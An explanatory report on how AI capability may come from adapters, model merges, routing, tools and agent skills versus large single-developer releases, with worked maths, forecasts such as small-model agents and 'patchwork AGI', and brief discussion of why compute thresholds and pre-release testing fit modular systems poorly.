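# Will AI capability come from combined modules, and can oversight keep up?

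## Adapters, merges and plugins: what the parts are and how they combine

An AI model can keep changing after its developer releases it. Other people train it further on their own data, attach small files of extra numbers to it, blend it with other models, or connect it to tools and written instructions. The original developer may not be involved and may never find out. One question is whether this kind of assembly will supply a growing share of what AI systems can do, or whether large single releases from a few developers will continue to supply most of it. Another is whether oversight can keep up, because the usual safety practices suit cases where one organisation trains a model, tests it and then releases it. To make sense of either question, we first need to know what the parts are and how they fit together.

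### Models, weights and hubs

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in grids (matrices) that are stacked in layers. The model converts text into numbers, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its matrices, and the model converts the last layer's output back into text. The weights determine what the model does, and a developer sets them by training. During training, a program compares the model's output with example data, measures the error, known as the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this a huge number of times. Leading models have more than a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of words and word fragments, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

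Few people can afford to train a model from scratch. Fine-tuning costs less because it starts with an existing model and trains it a little more on new data, say a few thousand court opinions. The existing model is called the base model, and the result is called a derivative. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer lets anyone download. Many people then post the result on a model hub, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face runs the best-known one.

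Some derivatives involve no new learning. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. The smaller version is usually somewhat less accurate. Hugging Face encourages developers to post quantized versions for users with limited computing power.

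The hub also keeps a rough record of each model's lineage, meaning the models it came from. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation for the description file that accompanies each model, lists four relations between a model and its parent: fine-tune, adapter, quantized version and merge. The uploader or their software names the parent in a field of that file, or all the parents for a merge, so the lineage record is only as accurate as those entries.

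### Adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so the derivative is as big as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, that meant 350 gigabytes for each new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights frozen and learning a compact correction to them. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, and it is now the commonest kind of adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a base model. For each matrix W that the adapter touches, the new matrix is

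W' = W + sBA

If W has n rows and m columns, then B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. The person training the adapter chooses the rank, r, and keeps it small. The constant s sets the strength of the correction; Hu and colleagues used α/r, with α fixed in advance. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base when training begins.

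An adapter is much smaller than the matrix it modifies. A and B together hold r × (n + m) numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, against n × m in the full matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. However, BA can shift the matrix in at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that this limit would not matter much because the change a new task needs is simple enough, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be sufficient where the full rank was 12,288. Adapting only two of the matrices in each layer, at rank 4, shrank the file for a task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions then need about 354 gigabytes of storage, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

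An adapter does nothing without its base model. A user can merge it into the base permanently by adding sBA to W, and the model then runs exactly as fast as it did without the adapter. If the user keeps the adapter separate, a single server can hold one copy of the base and many adapters, and use different adapters for different customers.

Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters with enough capacity for the data matched full fine-tuning, but they learned less efficiently once the data exceeded that capacity. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and training rewards the successful attempts, even rank-1 adapters, the smallest tested, matched full fine-tuning. The company's explanation is that each attempt provides only about one bit of information,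 which is whether the answer was right. At that rate, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million weights to store them in.

So an adapter can hold much of what later training adds to a model. This doesn't show that it could replace the initial training, and LoRA falls short on datasets of that scale, according to the same study. LoRA also saves more memory than compute, since every training step still runs through the whole base model. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of what full fine-tuning uses.

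### Merging

A merge is a single model that someone produces by arithmetic on the weights of two or more others, usually with no further training. The simplest version is a plain average. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, write it as

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

where θ stands for all the weights of a model in one long list. The result is the same size as any one of its parents and costs the same to run. *Model soups*, a 2022 paper, made the method popular for a modest purpose. Developers often fine-tune a model several times with different settings and keep the best attempt; *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging the attempts often gives a better model than any of them.

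Combining different skills takes one more idea. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and called the difference a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

A task vector τ contains only what fine-tuning changed. Adding λτ to the base model applies that change, with the number λ setting its strength. Adding several task vectors is meant to add several skills. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives the example of merging a model that can write code with one that speaks Japanese to get one that can code in Japanese. Task vectors can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. For a matrix with a LoRA adapter,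 the task vector is sBA, so adapters merge by the same arithmetic.

Plain averaging turns out to be the same thing as adding all N task vectors at a strength of 1/N. That is its weakness. A weight that mattered to only one of the models gets just a fraction of its change. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified this dilution, along with outright conflicts where one model raised a weight and another lowered it, as the main reasons merges lose skill. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

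1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes and reset the others to zero. Keeping the top 20% left the performance of the individual models about where it was.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes across models. If the total is positive the merged weight will go up, and if it is negative the weight will go down.
3. Average what agrees. For each weight, take the mean of only those changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.

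The outcome, times a strength λ, is then added to the base. Two weights are enough to see the difference, with λ at 1:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Model A | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Task vector of A | +0.4 | 0 |
| Task vector of B | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Plain average | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| TIES merge | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Plain averaging shrinks A's change of +0.4 on the first weight to +0.1 and halves B's +0.6 on the second, while the TIES merge keeps both in full. TIES removes B's −0.2 on the first weight, either during trimming, if that keeps only the larger change in each model, or during the sign election, because A's +0.4 is larger. The merged model therefore lacks whatever that −0.2 did for model B, and such conflicts become more common as the number of models rises. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging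 Collapse* (2026) found that merging many models at once often loses much of their skill, whichever technique one uses.

### Why merging needs a common ancestor

Adding weights entry by entry requires the two lists to line up, so the models must share an architecture, with the same number of layers of the same sizes. This is far from enough, because the order of the units (often called neurons) within each layer is arbitrary. Suppose one small image model has a first unit that responds to vertical edges and a second that responds to horizontal ones, and another model has the same two units in the opposite order. The two models behave identically, but averaging their weights would turn both units into the same mixture of the vertical and horizontal detectors. A layer with only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, so two models trained separately will practically never match by chance.

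Fine-tuning from a shared base avoids the problem, because the base has already fixed which unit does what. Fine-tuning also typically moves the weights only a little, so the models stay close together. This matters because, by Song and Zheng's bound, the loss of the midpoint between two models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve and the last term is the squared distance between the models. Separate training runs end up far apart, which makes the bound almost useless. A shared base is usually but not always required, since researchers have methods for reordering one model's units to match another's before averaging. In practice, people working with models from a hub merge them within families, each of which goes back to some developer's base model.

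### Routing

A merge is fixed once made. Routing keeps the modules separate and picks among them for each input. In the case of adapters, one layer of a routed system computes

h = Wx + g₁(x)s₁B₁A₁x + g₂(x)s₂B₂A₂x + …

where x is the layer's input, h is its output, and g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on are the shares that a router, usually a small network or a similarity measure, gives to each adapter. Many routers set most shares to zero. If the shares never varied with x, the whole sum would reduce to one fixed correction to W, which is a merge.

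*A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) sorts such systems partly by how often they choose which adapters to use. AdapterSoup chooses once per task. It compares sample text from the new task with the training text of each of 21 adapters, then averages the adapters whose text is closest. Mo'LoRA chooses once per query, weighting each adapter by how close the query is to the cluster of examples that adapter was trained on. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) describes Arrow, which chooses again for every word fragment at every layer.

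Routing resembles the "mixture of experts" design of many large models, which also sends each input through only some of the network and uses similar mathematics. But in a typical mixture of experts, one developer trains all the experts together, while the systems in the 2024 survey reuse experts that unconnected people trained and shared. This makes routing harder, because some methods need the contributors' training data, or statistics about it, and people who post models on hubs typically don't include the data.

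### Parts outside the weights

A plugin extends a system without changing any model's weights, though Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024) also use the term for LoRA adapters in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*. The simplest kind is a tool connection, which lets a model search a database or run a program. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents an open standard for these connections. The owner of some data or software sets up a server that follows the standard, and any AI application that also follows it can connect without custom code for each pairing.

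An agent is a model running in a loop, taking actions with tools until a task is done. An agent skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, plus any useful scripts or reference material. According to Agent Skills, the site for the format, an agent starts with only each skill's name and a short description. When a task fits the description, the full instructions enter the agent's context, the text it is working from, and it opens other files or runs code only as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a PDF skill for the company's model Claude, which could already understand PDF documents but had trouble filling in forms. The skill includes a page of instructions on forms and a short Python program that extracts a form's fields. Claude can run the program without loading either the program or the PDF into its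 context.

An adapter fits one base model, whereas a skill is mostly plain language. This matters for the forecasts because a skill can move between agents that run on rival developers' models, and someone with no knowledge of machine learning can write one.

A program coordinates all these parts. It might send a question to a search engine, pass the results to one model for a draft, and pass the draft to a second model for checking. Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues, in *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*, call any such arrangement of interacting models, retrievers and external tools a compound AI system. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, argued that the best results in AI were increasingly coming from such systems rather than from single models.

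### Three questions inside "fragmentation"

People who say that AI development is fragmenting may mean that many people make the parts, that capability comes from many sources, or that someone other than the original developer assembles the final system. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A company can fine-tune its own model six ways and average the results. Crisostomi reports that industry often does this to get its best models. This is merging, but a single organisation makes every part, supplies all the capability and does the assembly, so development has not fragmented across organisations.

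Liu and colleagues collected 958 adapters that users had posted for one Llama model and merged selections of them to improve the model on new tasks. Adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well as the real ones, so although the real ones came from hundreds of makers, the gains apparently owed little to what those makers had trained them to do. Skill did carry over when the researchers built adapters closely related to the test tasks, so the result applies to the adapters people find on a hub, not to adapters in general. It is still a good reason not to treat the number of modules as a measure of where capability comes from.

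A better way to measure a part's contribution is to remove or swap it and see what the system can no longer do. But when a capability needs both the base model and the module, there is no exact way to determine how much each contributes. For example, Claude handles forms badly without the form-filling skill, but a much weaker model might handle them badly even with it.

A firm may assemble a system without training any part of it, taking a model from one developer, a database connection from another and skills from a third. Because an agent loads skills as tasks require them, a particular combination may first occur while the system is running, without anyone having chosen it.

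Oversight has mostly applied to the original developer, through compute thresholds and pre-deployment evaluation. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model, and regulators treat it as a rough proxy for capability. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or conduct before its release. Neither instrument is well suited to the parts described in this section. Averaging two models of 8 billion weights each takes about 16 billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds, and writing a skill takes no training compute. Testing before release can cover only the modules that exist by then and that the testers think to try. Downstream modifiers, the people and firms who alter a model that someone else made, control later changes.

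## The case that capability will come from assembled parts

The forecast that assembled parts will supply a growing share of AI capability has several versions, and someone can accept one without the others. Some researchers want a large community to build models together, as programmers build open-source software. Others expect businesses to hand most work to small specialised models because they cost less. In the most ambitious version, general intelligence may first appear in a network of limited systems rather than in any single model. All of these versions draw on an older idea about why complicated things tend to have parts.

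### Why parts can improve faster than wholes

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, they put down their work, and whatever is unfinished falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on it. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he was working on.

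Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call while either of them adds a part. Tempus then completes 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of all attempts, about 44 in a million, while Hora completes 0.99¹⁰, about nine in ten. Hora has to finish 111 units per watch instead of one, but a call costs Hora about 5 parts' worth of work against 100 for Tempus. Simon combined these ratios and estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives nearer 2,000, which makes the same point.)

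Simon also described systems whose parts are separable because interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. He called these systems "nearly decomposable". His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. Someone can therefore study one room over a short period and ignore the others.

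In *Design Rules, Volume 1*, Baldwin and Clark (2000) built a theory of industrial change on modularity. Designers first set the design rules, which fix how the parts must fit together. Anyone who follows the rules can then redesign a part independently. Baldwin and Clark explain in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* that this gives designers options, since they can replace a poor solution in one module and leave the rest alone.

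A small example shows what such options are worth. Suppose a product has two halves, and a redesign of either half is equally likely to make the product one unit better or one unit worse. If the halves are inseparable, the firm must accept both redesigns or neither. It gains two units a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages half a unit. If the halves are separable, the firm keeps only the redesigns that work and gains one unit on average.

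Baldwin and Clark's main example was the computer industry. IBM built its System/360 computers from modules, and other firms began selling, without IBM's permission, devices that plugged into them. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the industry, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems. Baldwin has since argued on the podcast The Innovation Show that companies must treat AI agents as modules in an architecture.

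### Building models like open-source software

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, proposed something similar for models in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, a 2023 opinion article in Communications of the ACM. Raffel complains that developers never update a pretrained model, meaning one that has been through its initial training, after they release it. People use it unchanged until a better one comes along. If the programming language Python had never been updated after its first release, it would lack many basic features and thousands of bug fixes that a scattered community contributed over decades. Since the initial training can cost millions of dollars, a few rich teams decide what everyone else will build on.

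Raffel wants model builders to copy the practices that make open-source software work:

- **Small updates.** A programmer sends only the lines that changed. Contributors to a model would need adapters or other compact updates.
- **Merging.** Maintainers need ways to combine changes that different people made at the same time.
- **Testing.** Software maintainers run automatic tests before they accept a change. A model is harder to test, because the question is whether it is acceptable for some use, not whether it is correct. Fine-tuning it on dozens of tasks after every change could be too expensive.
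- **Version numbers.** A minor patch would change some weights and guarantee no significant loss on supported tasks. A major release could replace the whole model.
- **Reusable components.** A core language model might take one module for a new language and another for looking things up in Wikipedia, with a record of which versions work together.

In *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*, Raffel and Nikhil Kandpal presented a version-control tool for the purpose. Raffel also told Analytics India Magazine that open development by a huge community is "a more effective and equitable mode of development" than closed development. His claim about effectiveness is a prediction, though equity is partly a question of values.

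Yadav, Raffel and colleagues survey "MoErging", the routing of work among experts (specialised models or adapters) from unconnected contributors, and list three attractions. One system draws on many people's data and computing without anyone having to gather them in one place. Someone can extend or repair one ability by adding or changing one expert. And the system might recombine fine-grained skills to do things that no contributor trained an expert to do.

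Recombination matters most for the forecast. Without it, the system can only pick the right expert for each job, so its abilities are the sum of what the contributors supplied. Yadav and colleagues write that such systems can "ideally" recombine skills, which is more a hope than a finding. They also report that researchers rarely compare these methods with one another. They add that if a method needs the contributors' training data as well as their experts, its only benefit is reusing computation the contributors have already done, since anyone with all that data could train one model on it.

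### Do weights have stable interfaces?

Baldwin and Clark's argument depends on interfaces not changing. In ordinary software, an interface might specify that a function takes a date and returns the day of the week. A programmer can rewrite everything inside the function as long as it still does that.

Nothing so explicit exists for neural network weights. If a base model's developer trains it further, an adapter made for the old weights will still load but may no longer work as intended. Raffel suggested only that adapters "might be reusable" after such an update, and described modular reuse of components as rare in machine learning.

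Weights are not nearly decomposable by default, either, which is why merging methods such as TIES have to discard some changes when models conflict.

On model hubs, a shared base model takes the place of design rules, but only for as long as people keep using it. When its developer releases a new model with freshly trained weights, the old modules don't fit, and their makers must either start again or stay with an ageing base. This is a serious weakness in the open-source analogy, since Python's contributors could build on decades of earlier work.

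Some MoErging methods try to create an interface. PHATGOOSE, for example, requires each contributor to add a training stage that produces a gate, which the router later uses to decide where to send the input. The system therefore can't use the many modules without gates that are already on hubs.

Interfaces between whole models and tools are much better than those inside the weights. A tool connection has a published format, and agents can exchange ordinary text. The format doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since instructions that suit one model may confuse another, but a developer can swap a model without rebuilding every tool. The modularity argument is therefore stronger for systems made of whole models and tools than for merges and adapters.

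### Small models for most of the work

An agent may call a language model many times during one task, often for routine work such as working out what a user wants, pulling figures from a document, or writing a tool call in an exact format. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that small models should handle most of these calls. The paper defines a model as small if it runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models under 10 billion weights met that definition.

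The researchers argue that small models are capable enough for the work, suit it better and cost less. Serving a 7-billion-weight model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion weights. Fine-tuning it takes a few hours on graphics processors, so a firm can add or fix a behaviour overnight. To convert an existing agent, they suggest that the firm record the agent's calls to its large model, remove sensitive data and group the calls into recurring tasks. The firm then fine-tunes a small model for each task, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples are generally enough, and repeats the process as usage changes. They call the result "Lego-like" because the system grows by adding small experts instead of using a bigger model.

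The possible savings are large, but they don't show where capability comes from. Suppose an agent's calls are all the same size and the firm moves 70% of them to a model that is 20 times cheaper. The bill falls to 0.30 + 0.70/20 = 0.335 of what it was, a saving of about two thirds. The large model still accounts for 0.30/0.335, or about 90%, of the remaining cost, and it probably keeps the hardest calls. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a survey from October 2025, describes this division of labour, with small models as the default and large ones reserved for difficult reasoning, safety-critical judgement and very long material.

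NVIDIA's researchers consider the objection that a large model will beat a small one of the same generation at any language task, however narrow. They reply that the small model can be specialised cheaply and can use more computation on each answer, and that agents break hard problems into pieces simple enough for it. Another objection is that a company serving one large model to everybody can keep its hardware busy, while a collection of specialists would often sit idle. The researchers concede that "the jury is still out" on this, and that the industry's head start with large models could decide the outcome.

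NVIDIA has a commercial interest here. The paper's examples include the company's own small models and its software for running them, although NVIDIA also sells the chips that run large ones. Much of the evidence on the small models' ability comes from their developers. A bigger problem for the forecast is that some of these models got much of their ability from large ones. One 7-billion-weight model, which outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, learned from text generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The conversion recipe can also involve training specialists to imitate the large model they replace.

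### General ability from a collection of services

Cheaper specialists could take over routine work without changing who builds the most capable systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the bolder claim that a growing collection of services could provide the broad abilities expected of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each service would do a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design. He called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Writers on advanced AI had mostly pictured AGI as a single agent that might improve itself.

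A collection of specialists will always have gaps. Drexler answers that AI can also take over the tasks that make up AI research, so one of the services would be developing new services. His slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, include the slogan that the C in CAIS ("comprehensive") does the work of the G in AGI ("general").

Drexler also suggested a way to match requests with the right service. A program would represent tasks and services as points in one mathematical space, with similar ones close together, and send each request to a nearby service. Each service covers a region of this space. A service that builds other services covers a very large region, but it is slow on first use because it has to gather data and train a new service.

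Drexler used human organisations to argue that assembled parts should beat one broad system. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different people can learn and practise them in parallel, and merging the two jobs would bring little benefit. He expected diminishing returns from broadening one system to cover all human knowledge.

In his 2023 review of that forecast, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single general technology turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that putting everything into one system adds complexity. He still thought his overall picture fit well, because people specialise general models through fine-tuning and prompts and combine them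 with other models and tools. That describes the products fairly, but many of those specialised parts get most of their ability from the underlying general model.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind revived the idea for language-model agents. By AGI they mean a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. They hypothesize that this level of ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI" and consider it highly plausible but neglected by safety researchers.

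The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model may reason at a doctoral level on one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Developers add scaffolding, the code and instructions around a model, to improve it in a particular domain, which sometimes makes it worse in others. This produces agents that are good at different things.

Cost keeps that population varied, because the best model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists may remain slightly cheaper even if the best models' prices fall a long way.

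These scattered skills can combine only if agents can find and use one another. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol make that possible, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that their spread may matter as much as progress in individual skills. The work must also be divided, which an orchestrator, a program or agent that assigns tasks, can do. A better orchestrator could suddenly raise the whole network's ability. The network might also manage without an orchestrator if agents can look up each other's skills and buy what they need.

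Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A takes the request and sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A combines the results into a summary. Together, the agents can do financial analysis that, by assumption, none of them could do alone.

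The example depends mostly on that assumption. A developer can give a single agent tools for search, document reading and code execution. An agent with all three might write the report alone, in which case the example shows the value of tools but not of having several agents. Dividing the work among agents also doesn't require several developers. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of a single base model, which they count as an advantage because it reduces conflicts within the group. Such a patchwork would be a distributed system, but its ability would come mostly from one company's model.

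The evidence for uneven skills also needs updating. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete software tasks only if they take a person less than three hours. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Skills may still be uneven, but the more a single agent can do, the fewer gaps it leaves for other agents to fill.

Tomašev and colleagues propose detecting a patchwork AGI by looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and look for stable, busy clusters, which the researchers call "intelligence cores".

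The most informative of these signs is a group solving tasks that no member can solve alone, but only if the comparison is fair. The single agent should get the same tools and the same amount of computing as the group. Otherwise, the group may succeed because of extra resources rather than teamwork. The communication map is easier to produce but is much weaker evidence, since heavy traffic between agents could just as well mean that they are wasting effort. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hires humans for narrow jobs as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the network sets its own objectives.

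### What each version predicts

These versions would leave different traces, and some could succeed while others fail.

| Version | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Community development | Outside contributors keep improving leading models through compatible updates, and routed systems do tasks that no contributor trained for | People keep replacing whole models, and old modules go out of use with them |
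| Small specialised models | Small models take a rising share of agents' calls and of spending | General models become cheap enough that firms don't bother with specialists |
| Comprehensive AI Services | The most capable systems coordinate many narrower ones, and making a single model broader brings diminishing returns | Single models keep getting broader and beat the specialists |
| Patchwork AGI | Groups of agents do a wide range of tasks that no member can do with equal tools and computing | A single agent matches the group, or reaches general ability first |

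Proponents offer more arguments than dates or probabilities. The NVIDIA researchers explicitly decline to say when small models will take over. They cite a projection that the market for AI agents will grow from $5.2 billion in late 2024 to nearly $200 billion by 2034, but this is equally consistent with agents that run on large models. They also cite an expectation that investment in central infrastructure for large models will pay off within three to four years, which is, if anything, evidence against a shift to small models.

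Tomašev and colleagues predict that if agents remain expensive to deploy, their networks will stay sparse and general ability will come later. If common standards bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero, they predict that the networks could grow complex faster than safety measures develop. *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, a forum post, does give probabilities for its predictions, but these concern the software people use to build models, not the source of the models' capability.

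Drexler came closest to giving a probability for the forecast itself in his 2023 review, where he thought it "very likely" that the best general-purpose language systems would use multiple models, even for tasks centred on language. A company could fulfil that prediction by combining several of its own models, without any outside contributor.

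## The case that a few large developers will keep supplying it

People who doubt that outsiders will supply a growing share of capability make one of two forecasts. In the integration forecast, complete systems from a few firms stay ahead, and each new release absorbs the useful additions outsiders made to the last one. In the shared-foundations forecast, a few firms train the base models and many others customise them, so development looks fragmented even though the underlying models come from a few firms. Both forecasts attribute most capability to a few developers, but they differ on whether those developers or outsiders finish the product.

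### What scale buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes at OpenAI and found that loss on unseen text, L, fell along a smooth curve as training compute, C, rose. With the compute used efficiently, the curve was roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Each further 11% cut costs ten times as much as the one before, and few firms can keep paying. If important abilities appear only at the lowest losses, the firms that can keep paying will get them first.

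The same curve also helps followers somewhat, since a rival with a tenth of the compute ends up with a loss only 12% higher. Better methods narrow the difference further. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scores 150 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure that Epoch labels speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148 on about an eleventh of the compute. So scale seems to give a developer a lead that it must keep spending money to maintain.

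Scale may also affect which research ideas people can find. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses improvements that help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his example, with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A volunteer with a few graphics processors would probably drop such an idea because they would see so little benefit, and better tools for merging contributions wouldn't change that.

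### Training all the skills together

Unlike people who train modules separately, a developer that holds all the training data can also look for one set of weights that suits every task.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, x and y, that both start at zero. One task requires x = 2, and the other requires x + y = 1. Someone training for the first task alone moves the weights to (2, 0), and someone training for the second alone takes the shortest route, to (0.5, 0.5). Adding the two changes gives (2.5, 0.5), which fails both tasks. Averaging them also fails both, and no other rescaling of the sum satisfies both. Joint training gives (2, −1), which satisfies both but requires lowering y, and neither contributor had a reason to do that.

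Real models have billions of weights, so two changes can often fit without interfering, and merging them then works well. The toy case shows only what can go wrong when skills overlap. Overlap can also help, because training on one skill may improve another, and a single training run can exploit that.

Integration can extend beyond the weights. When OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra*, it also updated the harness of its Codex agent, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. OpenAI reported that the two changes together made tasks on one web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times faster. It's hard to say how much the harness contributed. OpenAI reported a similar speed-up on a different computer-use test, from about 75 minutes per task to 40, without mentioning the harness. The announcement also quotes the makers of Devin, an outside coding agent, who put Astra into their own harness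 on launch day and got their best results yet on an internal test, so the model was evidently useful without OpenAI's harness.

### Why add-ons go out of date

A new base model can make old adapters unnecessary as well as incompatible, since its developer may have trained it on the tasks those adapters were built for. Developers can see what people build on their models and have a strong incentive to include the popular capabilities in the next one.

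The best-known case is a whole specialised model, not an add-on. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-weight model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained largely on financial text. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 answered questions about financial reports better than Bloomberg's model did, though GPT-4 wasn't built for finance.

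Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of how fast this can happen. OpenAI's best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, about a point a month. An add-on that raised GPT-5's score by three points but that nobody could transfer to a newer model would have lost its advantage in about three months.

Absorption should work best for general skills, such as filling in forms or writing in a common programming language. A model can't easily absorb a company's private records or facts that change daily. A database connection stays valuable however good the next model is, and may become more valuable, since a better model makes better use of the data. The integration forecast is therefore stronger for adapters and for skills that teach general methods than for tools that supply something the model can't have learned.

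### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, records how well the company's base models predict unseen text. Large developers usually keep such data private. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the field's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, the firms that can afford that process supply most of the capability, even if others apply the techniques.

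The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next word or word fragment, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or 37%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

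Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes about one at the new rate.

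Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress before 2026 must have come from something other than lower loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes that the gains in that period came almost entirely from post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, and from the shift to models that reason at length. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

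o3's large improvement came from extra training on a base model that was no better at prediction, which is evidence against equating capability with the initial training run. Thinking Machines Lab found that tiny adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, which suggests that some of the improvement might even have fitted in a small file, although nobody has shown this for o3. But OpenAI did the extra training itself and released the result as a complete model, so the improvement still came from one firm.

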